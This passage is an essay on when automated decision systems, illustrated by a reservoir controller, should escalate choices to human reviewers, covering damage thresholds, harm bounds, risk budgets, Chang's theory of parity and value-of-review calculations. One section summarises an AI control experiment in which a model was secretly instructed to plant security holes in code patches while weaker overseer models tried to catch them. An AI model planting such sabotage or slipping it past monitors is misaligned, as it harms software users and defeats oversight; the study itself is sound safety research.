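Aijaz and colleagues conclude that a small $\theta$ adds ethical competence with little loss of performance. Their results don't establish this, because they reported only classification scores and didn't measure how bad the worst decisions were before and after adding the term. A score of 97.38% is consistent with the term removing the worst decisions with little loss of performance, but also with it changing hardly anything. The row for $\theta = 1.0$ is also puzzling, because the printed formula divides by zero there.

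The paper describes the method as a hard constraint on the worst cases, but the method only adds a term to the loss, which penalizes those cases without ruling them out. The shortfall is also an average over the worst decisions among many applicants, whereas the damage trigger needs an average over the worst outcomes of one decision, as in the reservoir example. The method has no human review step. It might give the designer a better model to use with a damage trigger, but it can't replace the trigger.

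### A penalty that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, deal with the problem that nobody knows in advance how cautious a system should be. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, sets the amount of caution from experience. It needs a cautious baseline action, written $a_0$, and several overseers that score each option. The overseers can be smaller models or any other program that returns a number. The steps are as follows:

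1. The main model gives each option a utility $U(a)$.
2. Each overseer $i$ gives each option a score $q_i(a)$. The penalty for an option is the total difference from the baseline, $\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|$.
3. The system chooses the option with the highest $U(a) - \lambda\,\Delta(a)$.
4. It observes the loss $\ell$, which is 0 if nothing bad happened and up to 1 if something did, and changes the weight of the penalty to $\lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha)$.

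The user sets $\alpha$, the acceptable long-run rate of bad outcomes, and $\eta$ controls the size of each adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, one bad outcome raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and one good outcome lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 good outcomes to offset a bad one, and the rate of bad outcomes settles near one in twenty.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to time $t$ is at most

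$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary picks. It takes time to become useful, though. If $\bar\lambda$ were 1, with $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the second term would still be about 0.11 after 100 decisions, more than twice a 5% target.

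In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. For the most thorough patch, it had a 50% chance of being secretly instructed to plant a security hole. Ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch, and each call included only the patch and four random files. The baseline was the patch Sonnet wrote with the least effort.

| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted hole | Issues solved |
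|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method hits its targets closely, which is impressive given how little the overseers could see. It is less clear whether the gains justify the damage. At the 5% target, the system solved 43 issues, compared with 36 for the baseline, but in doing so it accepted 15 patches with a deliberate security hole. Few software companies would accept that trade-off. The experimenters also knew which patches carried the instruction, so the system learned after every choice whether it had made a mistake. A dam operator might find out within days, but a bank may not find out for years. Overman and Bayati show that a bounded delay only slows convergence.

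The other experiment used text-based adventure games with moral choices. The loss included only avoidable violations, those beyond what the least harmful option would have involved, as counted by a Claude model. Over ten runs of 100 steps in one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produced violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. At the 15% target the average reward was 55.5, about the same as the 54.0 without oversight, so in that game the agent committed fewer violations without losing reward.

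Overman and Bayati list deferring as a possible baseline. If the baseline is "pass this to a person", the method becomes a kind of damage trigger whose strictness adjusts to the record. But the proof assumes that the baseline never causes loss, and at the reservoir, waiting for a person can cause an overflow. The penalty depends on the absolute difference from the baseline, so an option that every overseer considers safer than the baseline gets the same penalty as one they consider more dangerous by the same amount.

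The method is a poor fit for rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge, because it controls a long-run rate. A dam that overflows catastrophically once in 10,000 decisions easily meets a 1% target. Over the thousands of uneventful decisions between overflows, the weight drifts down, so the system is least cautious when a big storm arrives.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A safeguard that works before the first disaster needs a cautious estimate of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes one. The system keeps many theories about how the world works and weights each by how well it fits the data. It then looks for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm, rather than averaging the theories' predictions.

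Suppose the reservoir model assigns weights to three possible conditions of an old levee. The levee may be sound (weight 0.70, with a 0.1% chance of a breach if the gates open), worn (weight 0.25, 1% chance) or undermined by burrowing animals (weight 0.05, 20% chance). The weighted average chance of a breach is 1.32%. If the limit is 5%, a trigger based on this average allows the release, but a trigger based on the highest of the three chances stops it.

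It is difficult to decide which theories count as plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank them from highest to lowest weight and keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to Overman and Bayati's target rate.) At $\alpha = 0.04$, the burrowing theory meets the threshold of 0.04, so it is kept and the estimate is 20%. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it falls short of the threshold of 0.1, so it is excluded and the estimate falls to 1%, below the plain average.

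They prove that if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the cautious estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. This holds even when the data are not independent samples. The result requires the true theory to be on the list, and nobody knows its starting weight in a real valley.

In a test of the idea, an agent played a game in which it chose among ten options with unknown average rewards for up to 25 turns. Any reward above a set level blew up the machine and ended the game. The agent started with 1,024 equally weighted theories about the rewards. Over 10,000 games, a safeguard that used the average over theories prevented all explosions when its limit was strict but allowed many when it was loose. The cautious safeguard rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0 and rarely rejected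 any when it was close to 1. At large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability in this game, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At that level, the safeguard seems to reject too many actions to be of much use. If it escalated them instead, people would have to decide nearly everything.

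*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design in which a safeguard estimates the probability of a harmful event if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The safeguard blocks the answer when the difference between the two is too large. The difference is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as a rise from 10% to 18%. This makes the safeguard sensitive to small risks that double.

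Measuring damage against inaction would change the result in case 3. Holding the water causes damage of 3,000 and releasing it causes 2,000, so if the fallback is to hold, releasing adds no harm and does not trigger human review. This measure is reasonable if the purpose is to stop the machine from making things worse, but wrong if the people whose land the machine floods are owed a human decision whatever the alternative was. Bengio and colleagues note that their measure assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that situations where abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis. Case 3 is such a situation because the reservoir is filling.

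### Many small decisions

A threshold on each decision can't limit total damage. Suppose the controller makes thirty releases in a month, each with predicted damage of 900. Each is below the review threshold of 1,000, so no person reviews any of them, though their predicted damage totals 27,000. A long wet spell could cause this. A system that keeps learning, and scores worse whenever it waits for a person, might also drift towards releases just below the threshold.

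The chance of disaster also grows with the number of decisions. Bengio and colleagues calculate for their 2024 game that a 10% chance of an explosion on each turn adds up to a 93% chance over 25 turns. Thirty independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of disaster, carry a 26% chance of at least one disaster.

The usual answer is a running damage budget. The system adds up the predicted damage of everything it has done in, say, the past 30 days, and escalates when the next action would take the total over a limit $B$:

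$$\text{damage in the last 30 days} + \text{damage of the next action} > B$$

With $B$ at 5,000, five releases with a mean damage of 900 each bring the total to 4,500. The sixth would make it 5,400, so it goes to a person. Adding the means is correct even if the damages are dependent, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

The budget should cover a rolling window, because one that resets on the first of each month allows 5,000 on the last day and another 5,000 the next morning. Once the actual damage is known, it should replace the prediction. Otherwise, a model that always predicts too little damage may never use up its budget. Thirty releases onto the same farm are worse for that farmer than thirty spread over a region, so the operators may want a budget for each valley as well as a total. The reviewer has to see the total and the earlier releases, because the sixth release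 looks harmless by itself. After the budget runs out, every small release goes to a person until the older damage leaves the window.

Research on software agents has the same problem. *CORA* (2026) describes an agent that operates a phone, carries out an action only if its risk score is below a calibrated threshold, and otherwise abstains. Its target is the average harm per step. If an agent takes 100 steps per task and one of them is always harmful, its harm rate is 1% per step, yet every task ends in harm. *G-CARB* (2026) instead counts harm over the whole run, and includes a result on how many harmless steps it takes to dilute one harmful action in a per-step average. Counting over the run also covers harm that comes from a combination of steps, as when an agent reads a private file and later sends a message containing the data.

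The same paper gives an example in which harmful and harmless runs look identical to the safeguard up to the last action, and half of all runs are harmful. To keep harm to 5% of runs, the safeguard can let the last action through at most 10% of the time, so it must also stop at least 90% of the harmless runs. Passing those cases to a person helps only if the person can detect a difference that the safeguard can't.

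Bengio and colleagues (2026) keep separate limits for each release and for everything the system does over its deployment. Their example is a mental health chatbot that makes users more vulnerable over many turns, each of which looks acceptable. Their safety argument assumes the total stays within its limit, and they say anyone who deploys such a system must show how the small increases add up. They suggest a fixed share for each release or a running risk budget, and leave the details to future work.

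### Who sets the number

All of these methods still require people to choose a number, whether it is a threshold, a tail share, a target rate or a budget. Overman and Bayati's system adjusts its level of caution automatically, but people choose the acceptable rate of bad outcomes that it aims for.

Armed forces have used damage thresholds to decide who must approve a strike. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has said that planners could go ahead with a strike on a top target if they expected fewer than 30 civilian deaths, but needed approval from the defence secretary or the president at 30 or more. Militaries usually classify such limits, so his figure can't be taken as current practice. An operator could use the same approach with several levels, such as requiring approval from the duty engineer for damage above 1,000 and from the regional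 authority above 10,000.

The example also shows two weaknesses of the limit. The expected number of deaths is a mean, so a 1% chance of killing 500 people in a shelter adds only 5 to the count. And people may come to treat every strike below the limit as approved, giving less thought to one with 29 expected deaths than to one with 30.

In medicine, Cohen, Nissanholtz-Gannot and Adler (2026), in *The AI inversion model*, are unusually frank about where their thresholds come from. Their proposed safeguard turns a recommendation into a vector and measures how similar it is to two reference points, one for extreme indifference to patients and one for justified medical need. It then calculates

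$$P = \frac{S_{\text{bad}}}{S_{\text{good}} + S_{\text{bad}}}$$

and approves the recommendation if $P$ is below 0.45, or rejects it and calls in a person if $P$ is above 0.55. In one invented scenario, a system proposes to start surgery without checking consent. The similarities are 0.85 to the bad point and 0.15 to the good one, so $P$ is 0.85 and the process stops. Cohen and colleagues call the two cut-offs "heuristic placeholders" and want ethics committees to set them for each hospital department, since intensive care and elective surgery tolerate different risks. They don't say what happens between 0.45 and 0.55.

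Their score measures how much a recommendation resembles indifference, not damage. Because it is a ratio, it also discards how closely the recommendation resembles either reference point. Similarities of 0.03 and 0.02 give $P = 0.6$, and so do similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, although the first recommendation hardly resembles either point. A committee would have to understand this before it could choose a sensible cut-off. Cohen and colleagues also want the reference points to update every day without human involvement, so a cut-off that the committee chose in January may mean something else by June.

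Letting the operator set the threshold creates a conflict of interest. A company that pays 5 for each review and little for flooded homes will prefer a high threshold, while residents of the valley will prefer a low one. If damage is measured only in euros, many more homes must be at risk in a poor district than in a rich one to trigger a review. Counting the homes or people affected as well as money would reduce this bias.

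People can test a threshold on past storms before agreeing to it. If a threshold of 1,000 would have sent forty decisions to a person in ten years but missed the release that flooded a school, the residents have a reason to ask for a lower threshold, or for an additional trigger based on the worst 5% of outcomes.

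## Sending close decisions to a person

The gap trigger sends a decision to a person when the best two options score almost the same, even if neither would do much harm. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* similarly argues that whether to delegate a decision to an AI system depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how high the stakes are.

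### Why a close call might belong to people

In case 2 of the four storms, holding the water and releasing it would each cause damage of 600, so the scores give the controller no reason to prefer either. But the options harm different people: holding puts the town below the dam at risk, while releasing floods pasture and leaves farms short of water in summer. If somebody has to lose, it is better for the people who will live with the result to decide than to use a tie-breaking rule.

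Letting the reviewer choose also loses little. With a margin of 10, choosing the second-best option lowers the model's estimated score by less than 10, and the review itself subtracts 5. The review can't gain much either if the score includes everything that matters, but it may gain more if the score leaves something out.

Tie-breaking matters more when one system settles many ties. A controller that always holds when the scores are level puts the same town at risk in every close storm. Studies have found similar uniformity in language models. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) gave people and 23 leading models ten choices between conflicting values, and counted only answers that stayed the same when the options changed places. In three of the ten, most model answers went against the human majority. In the other seven, the majority option received 52% to 74% of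 people's answers and 87% to 99% of the models' answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also found models returning one dominant option in organ-allocation cases on which people disagreed.

*Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025) tested language models on a tragic trade-off. The models expressed anguish and then chose uniformly, according to the Ash Center, the Harvard institute that published the study. Undecided people in earlier research chose roughly at random. The models were answering questions, so the results don't carry over directly to a controller that compares two numbers. Uniform answers aren't necessarily wrong, since a system that always sides with a 60% majority may be doing what it should. But a narrow majority can turn into a nearly invariable policy without anyone deciding that it should.

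### Chang's argument for parity

The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a deeper reason for involving a person. She thinks that some pairs of options are on a par, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) describes a hard choice as one where each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. The person's reasons for choosing one over the other have then "run out".

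She rejects several other explanations of why such choices are hard. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because people can find a choice hard even when they are the authority on the question, such as which of two desserts tastes better to them now. The lack of a common unit isn't enough to make a choice hard either. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement clearly contributes more to a person's well-being. And if the options couldn't be compared, it would be difficult to explain how people sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to choose one of them.

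Her main evidence is the small-improvement argument. In one of her examples, a patient has to choose between a week of severe pain and a year of medium-grade headache, and only the amount of pain matters. Suppose the doctors can shorten the week by a day:

1. The patient judges that neither the week of severe pain nor the year of headache is less painful overall.
2. Six days of severe pain are less painful than seven.
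3. The patient judges that six days of severe pain are still not less painful than the year of headache.
4. If the seven days and the year were equally painful, six days would have to be less painful than the year, because anything that beats one of two equals beats the other. By step 3 it doesn't, so the two are not equal.
5. The week is therefore neither better than the year, nor worse, nor equal to it.

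The argument fails if the basis of comparison changes halfway through, for example from pain to convenience, so Chang fixes what she calls a covering consideration at the start. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) apply this to machines, arguing that an algorithm can compare very different items if the comparison has a covering value, though the algorithm may need parity as one of its possible results.

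The five steps show only that none of the usual three relations holds, but they leave open whether the patient can compare the treatments at all. Chang takes up that question in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) with an argument from a chain of small changes. Thirty years of headache would clearly be worse than the week of severe pain, so those two are comparable. Shortening the headache by one day should not suddenly make them incomparable, so repeating that step down to one year should leave them comparable too. Critics are suspicious of this reasoning because it resembles the argument that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else.

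A sceptic can also attack step 3 by suggesting that perhaps one treatment really is less painful and the patient can't tell which. Chang answers by making the improvement larger than the patient's margin of error. But someone may be very accurate in comparing six days of a pain with seven days of the same pain, and much less accurate in comparing that pain with a headache. An improvement that is obvious in the first comparison could still be too small to settle the second. Chang would probably reply that the patient has authority over the second comparison too, which is plausible for pain but much less so for floods.

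If close decisions are hard only because people lack information, a model with better forecasts could eventually take them over. But better forecasts won't settle a choice between options that are on a par.

### Where Chang puts the person

Ruth Chang thinks AI design wrongly assumes that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) reports that she wants a fourth output, in which the AI defers to a person. But in *Human in the Loop!*, she calls the proposal to use technology only as an aid unfortunate, partly because no government could enforce it worldwide and partly because algorithms already decide what news people read and who gets a mortgage.

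Her case for stopping specifically at hard choices depends on when it is acceptable to flip a coin. If a machine is uncertain, if its options can't be compared, or if a vague concept leaves the answer open, she thinks the relation between the options doesn't rule out an arbitrary pick. When options are on a par, she thinks it is never acceptable to choose arbitrarily, though there may be outside reasons to do so, such as lack of time.

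Unlike a coin, a person can commit to an option. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, gives the example of choosing between philosophy and commercial law. Committing to philosophy gives someone a new reason to be a philosopher. Chang holds that a machine can't create such reasons for anyone. People can also drift into an option without committing to it, which she considers a pity but not irrational. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, agrees that the commitment has to come from the person, though he thinks AI can help form the reasons.

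The interviewer objected that a machine that forces an answer would make bad decisions only in the hard cases, and that most of its decisions would be fine. Chang compared the machine to parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice might be good, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted.

Her reply supports the gap trigger most strongly when the reviewer is the person affected, such as a patient choosing a treatment. It gives much less support to using the trigger in the reservoir controller, because the duty engineer who answers the call at night may live far from the valley and is in much the same position towards the farmers as the parents are towards the child. If commitment is the reason for the review, the question should go to the residents or a body that represents them.

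Chang is trying to build such a system in the Parity Model project. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes it as a one-year project on simplified "toy" models, and its team includes the roboticist Nick Hawes and the logician Kit Fine. The British government's AI Security Institute lists it among the projects it funds. In the recruitment strand, a rule-based program compares job candidates and flags hard choices to the hiring committee, whose members clarify which values matter most in each case. Their answers also change how the program treats later candidates. In the other strand, the team is developing an app that uses a language model to help people find out whether they face a hard choice and what they might commit to. A separate early-stage project would build similar tools for senior military commanders.

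The project does not seem to have published results by October 2026, so nobody outside it can tell how often the program would flag a choice or whether people would agree with the flags. In the interview, Chang said the change to AI design would be expensive.

### Why a small gap is not parity

The gap trigger measures something different from what Chang proposes, although it may look like a simple version of her proposal because it adds a fourth output to a system that otherwise picks a winner. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains that a utility function can't represent parity because it gives each option a real number, and of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

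In Chang's dessert example, which Goodman also uses, Alice finds apple pie on a par with lemon sorbet. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but she still finds it on a par with the sorbet. Suppose the plain pie scores 10 points and the pie with cream scores 11. The sorbet must score exactly 10, because otherwise it would be better or worse than the plain pie. But then the pie with cream would be better than the sorbet, which Alice denies.

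Treating any difference below 2 as parity doesn't fix the single score. The sorbet can then have 10 points and be on a par with both pies, but the two pies are only 1 point apart, so they also count as on a par with each other, and the system would ask Alice whether she wants free whipped cream. A larger or smaller margin doesn't help. If two options tie, an improved version of one of them leads both originals by the same amount, so a trigger based only on the gap must escalate both comparisons or neither. Chang proves more generally, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that parity can't exist if each option's value is an interval on a scale. A margin of 10 amounts to giving every score an interval of 5 on either side and escalating when two intervals overlap. The "morally grey" band near zero in Aijaz and colleagues' method is also a band on one number.

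The controller therefore makes two kinds of mistake. It asks a person to choose between two identical gates, because their scores are equal. It also decides some hard choices alone, because its score assigns a weight to everything, and those weights can put one option ahead by more than 10. The gap between total scores doesn't show how much of it depends on a disputed weight.

Goodman also concludes that a system that learns people's values by watching them choose, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes, can learn a preference that didn't exist before the choice. If Alice picks the pie, an observer who assumes she has a utility function will infer that she likes it at least as much as the sorbet. But she may have found the two on a par and then committed to the pie, or drifted into choosing it.

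Goodman also argues that designing an AI system involves hard choices, using fairness in hiring as his example. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three natural conditions can't generally all be met at once. Goodman concludes that some of the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. The conflict alone doesn't establish parity, since one of two conflicting goals can be clearly more important in a given case. His broader claim, that parity puts a hard limit on AI decision making, also goes further than his argument about utility functions. That argument shows that a single number can't represent parity, but it doesn't rule out a system that uses several numbers to detect a hard choice and refer it to a person.

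### Finding hard choices and resolving them

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, criticises Chang and Goodman for not saying clearly which kinds of AI they mean or why a machine needs to recognise hard choices. People have long used ordinary software to make decisions without asking this of it. Wang divides the difficulty into an Identification Problem and a Resolution Problem. He calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal, whatever the explanation. This class is wider than Chang's parity, and Chang uses "incommensurable" differently, for options that lack a common unit.

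The Identification Problem is that systems designed to optimise can't tell incommensurable options from others. Wang considers the two standard ways of handling several objectives. The first gives each objective a weight and adds them up, as a self-driving car does with safety, comfort and progress, and this always ranks the options or makes them equal. The second lists every option that no other option beats on all objectives at once, known as the Pareto front. This list is far too broad to pick out the hard choices. It could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake is better on one objective, but no one would find that choice hard.

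Wang considers other possible detectors. A model may spread its probabilities evenly over the options, but it can do this either because the options are equal or because it is uncertain. A language model can say that a choice is hard and give good reasons, but Wang regards this as predicting what people would say, not as weighing the options. Training on human choices has the defect Goodman points out. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people say which of two outputs they prefer and the learner fits a model that reproduces their answers as closely as possible. Someone choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona might answer "Lisbon" because they already preferred it, because they picked arbitrarily, or because they came to prefer it while deliberating, and the recorded answer is the same.

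Wang cares about this because, on most views of ethics, no set of weights is exactly correct. Even experts who agreed about everything might agree that several ways of trading efficiency against fairness are permissible. A system that uses one exact set of weights would then assign high confidence to one answer in cases where the experts are sure that there is no single answer.

Even a system that can identify hard choices still faces the Resolution Problem. Wang uses Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student starts with no preference and has to form one by deliberating and changing what he cares about. No known technique lets an AI system revise its objectives in that way. Some systems can adjust their own rewards, but only under higher-level rules that people wrote. Wang doubts that giving machines more freedom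 to revise their goals would be wise, because they might end up with dangerous ones.

Wang thinks human review is often unsuitable for close decisions. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and probably dangerous, and he expects the same problem in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. The alternative is to pick arbitrarily. Unlike Chang, Wang sees nothing wrong with this when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, though he agrees that it would be inappropriate for Sartre's student. His objection to human review is weaker for the reservoir controller, which makes few decisions and has hours to make them before a storm. Wang suggests concentrating on systems that don't have to choose often or fast.

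One of his examples also suggests a compromise for faster systems. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance, and left the choice among the best rules to policymakers. People make the hard choice once, when they choose the rule, and the rule then ranks the patients immediately whenever a liver becomes available. The drawback is that nobody checks individual cases for anything unusual.

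### Comparing several weightings

A defender of the gap trigger can accept most of these criticisms and change what the trigger measures. Wang sketches a way to do this, based on a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. The system keeps several scoring functions with slightly different weights, each representing a permissible way to trade off the objectives. If every function scores the same option highest, the system takes it. If every function scores the options equally, it takes either. Otherwise, the choice is hard.

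Suppose releasing the water would cause 300 in losses and force 10 households out of their homes for a week. Holding it would cause 500 in losses and displace 4 households. The controller's usual price for a displaced household is 30, but the water authority accepts any figure from 20 to 40 as reasonable. In the table, "improved holding" means holding with extra sandbags, which reduce the losses from 500 to 495. The gap trigger uses the price of 30 and the usual margin of 10.

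| Comparison | Price 20 | Price 30 | Price 40 | Gap trigger | Weightings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release or hold | release by 80 | release by 20 | hold by 40 | doesn't fire | yes |
| Release or improved holding | release by 75 | release by 15 | hold by 45 | doesn't fire | yes |
| Hold or improved holding | improved by 5 | improved by 5 | improved by 5 | fires | no |
| Two identical gates | equal | equal | equal | fires | no |

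By the standards of the small-improvement argument, the gap trigger gets all four cases wrong. It lets the system open the gates without review in the first two, where the answer depends on how much a week out of one's home matters, and sends the sandbags and the identical gates to a person. The test for disagreement does the opposite. As Chang's argument requires, the improvement in the second row doesn't settle the choice. The example is invented to show the difference, and the two tests would probably agree in many real decisions.

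The system could also learn from the reviewers, much as in Chang's recruitment program. If the water authority commits to keeping people in their homes and narrows the range to between 35 and 40, holding is the better choice at every value in that range, and the controller can handle the next storm of this kind without review.

Wang has sketched the idea but not built it, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one score. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a related program that scores plans under several moral theories at once and calculates a "non-acceptability" figure for the plan it prefers. In its test case, Hal urgently needs insulin, and Carla may suffer if he gets it. The figure was 0 when the program seems to have put either person's interests first, and 0.109 when it ranked them equally. Adding a theory about stealing to the equal ranking raised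 it to 0.237. Each run took less than a tenth of a second. A designer could send a decision to a person when the figure passes a limit, but the program doesn't do this itself, and this is one small example.

Disagreement between weightings does not prove parity, because it would also appear if a single weighting were correct and the authority didn't know it. This distinction may matter little when deciding whether to call a reviewer, but it affects what the reviewer should do next. More research could identify an unknown correct weighting, but it could not resolve parity.

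The result also depends heavily on the range of weights. The two options tie when a displaced household has a weight of about 33. With a range from 20 to 30, every weighting would favor releasing the water, and the controller would do so without asking a person. A range from 1 to 1,000 would send a large share of decisions to a person. Somebody has to decide which weights are reasonable, and the operator has the same conflict of interest here as with the damage threshold.

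## Asking a person only when the answer is worth its cost

Neither the high-damage trigger nor the close-decision trigger measures whether a person would improve the decision. A decision theorist would replace both with a single test that escalates a decision when the *value of review*, the expected improvement in outcome from human review, exceeds the cost of the review. On this view, the two triggers are rough substitutes for when nobody can calculate that value.

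Ronald Howard founded the theory behind this test in 1966. *The Value of Information in War* illustrates it with someone deciding whether to buy an umbrella when there is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit. Without the umbrella, their expected loss is $50, so if it costs $20 and they have no forecast, they should buy it. With a perfect forecast, they would buy it only when rain was coming, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18. If the umbrella were free, they would take it whatever the forecast, so the forecast would be worth nothing. A review likewise has value only if it might change the decision.

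### Chow's rule

The calculation is simplest when an answer is either right or wrong. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify something. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the same paper with the version that uses explicit losses, in which the system refuses when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from refusing.

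Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best answer is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of a review. Acting alone costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Asking a reviewer who is never wrong costs $c$. Asking is cheaper when $c < (1-p)L$, which is the same as

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With a review cost of 5 and an error cost of 100, the system should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If an error costs 10,000, it should ask whenever it is less than 99.95% sure. If an error costs only 4, the right-hand side is negative and the system should never ask. So the rule already combines uncertainty with the size of the possible loss, which the two triggers treat separately.

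Real reviewers make mistakes. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, an independent researcher's paper on language models, describes Bayesian Self-Escalation, in which a small model hands a task to a larger and more expensive one. The arithmetic is the same if the helper is a person. A helper who is right with probability $q$ still leaves an expected error cost of $(1-q)L$, so asking is cheaper when $c + (1-q)L < (1-p)L$, or

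$$p < q - \frac{c}{L}$$

Chow's rule is the special case $q = 1$. With $q = 0.9$, a review cost of 5 and an error cost of 100, the system should ask only when it is less than 85% sure. A higher error cost raises this threshold towards 90% but never beyond it. If the model is right 92% of the time on some kind of case and the person 90%, no amount of damage makes it worthwhile to let the person decide instead. This is a problem for the damage trigger, which treats a large loss as reason enough. (A person who combines the model's answer with their own knowledge might beat both figures.)

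The two kinds of error often have different costs, and that changes which cases are close. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) assume equal costs and a perfect reviewer. If $p$ here is the probability that a case is positive, a review then prevents $\min\{p, 1-p\}$ errors on average, so a team with a fixed number of reviews should spend them on the cases nearest 50%. But suppose a missed fraud costs a bank 1,000 and blocking an honest payment costs 50. If $p$ is the chance of fraud, letting a payment through costs $1{,}000p$ on average and blocking it costs $50(1-p)$. These are equal when the chance of fraud is about 4.8%, and a perfect review is worth most there, about 48. At 50% it is worth only 25, because the bank would block the payment without a review, at an average cost of 25. The best payment to review is therefore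 the one where the two options' expected costs are closest, even if it is almost certainly honest.

A bank can also calculate the most it should pay for a review. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, divide the reduction in average error cost from an escalation rule by the share of cases escalated. If errors cost 8 per decision without the rule and 3 with it, and the rule escalates 20% of decisions, the break-even price is 25 per review. They derive the formula for a perfect reviewer and add an expected error cost for a fallible one. They report that their rule lowered expected costs under realistic review budgets in tests on 15 public datasets. Because the break-even price is an average, a rule can be worth its cost overall even if half of the reviews it triggers are pointless.

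### Two options and an uncertain gap

The reservoir controller's choice can be wrong by a little or by a lot, so a single error cost doesn't describe it. Let $d$ be the best option's predicted lead over the second, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the model's error. The true lead $D$ then follows a bell curve centred on $d$ with spread $s$. The value of a perfect review follows in three steps:

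1. Without a review the controller takes the option it ranks first. Measured against the second option, it gets $D$, which may turn out to be negative.
2. A perfect reviewer takes the first option if $D$ is positive and the second if $D$ is negative, and so gets the larger of $D$ and 0.
3. The review therefore gains nothing when $D$ is positive and gains $-D$ when $D$ is negative.

Averaging the gain over the bell curve gives

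$$\text{value of review} = s\,[\,\varphi(z) - z\,\Phi(-z)\,], \qquad z = \frac{|d|}{s}$$

Here $z$ is the predicted lead divided by the standard deviation of the model's error. $\Phi(-z)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $-z$, which is the chance that the second option is actually better. $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve at $z$, or $e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The bracket equals the integral $\int_z^\infty (x-z)\varphi(x)\,dx$, in which the $x$ term gives $\varphi(z)$ and the $-z$ term gives $-z\,\Phi(-z)$. The bracket falls from 0.399 at $z = 0$ to 0.083 at 1, 0.0085 at 2 and 0.0004 at 3.

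For case 4, the lead is 100 and the error 200, so $z = 0.5$ and the value is 200 × (0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309), or about 40. The table lists all four storms.

| Case | Utility gap | Error | Chance the second option is better | Value of a perfect review | Trigger that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 0.8 | gap |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 50% | 80 | gap |
| 3 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.00001 | damage |
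| 4 | 100 | 200 | 31% | 40 | none |

A review costs 5,000 euros. The tie in case 1 is not worth reviewing, because even a perfect choice between the options gains only 800 euros on average. The tie in case 2 is well worth reviewing. In case 3, the review is worth about one cent if the model's error estimate is right. A review of case 4, which neither trigger caught, is worth eight times its cost, because there is nearly a one-in-three chance that the controller is about to open the gates when it should hold the water.

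Over the four storms, the triggers lead to three reviews, which cost 15 and gain 81, while the value test leads to two, which cost 10 and gain 119.

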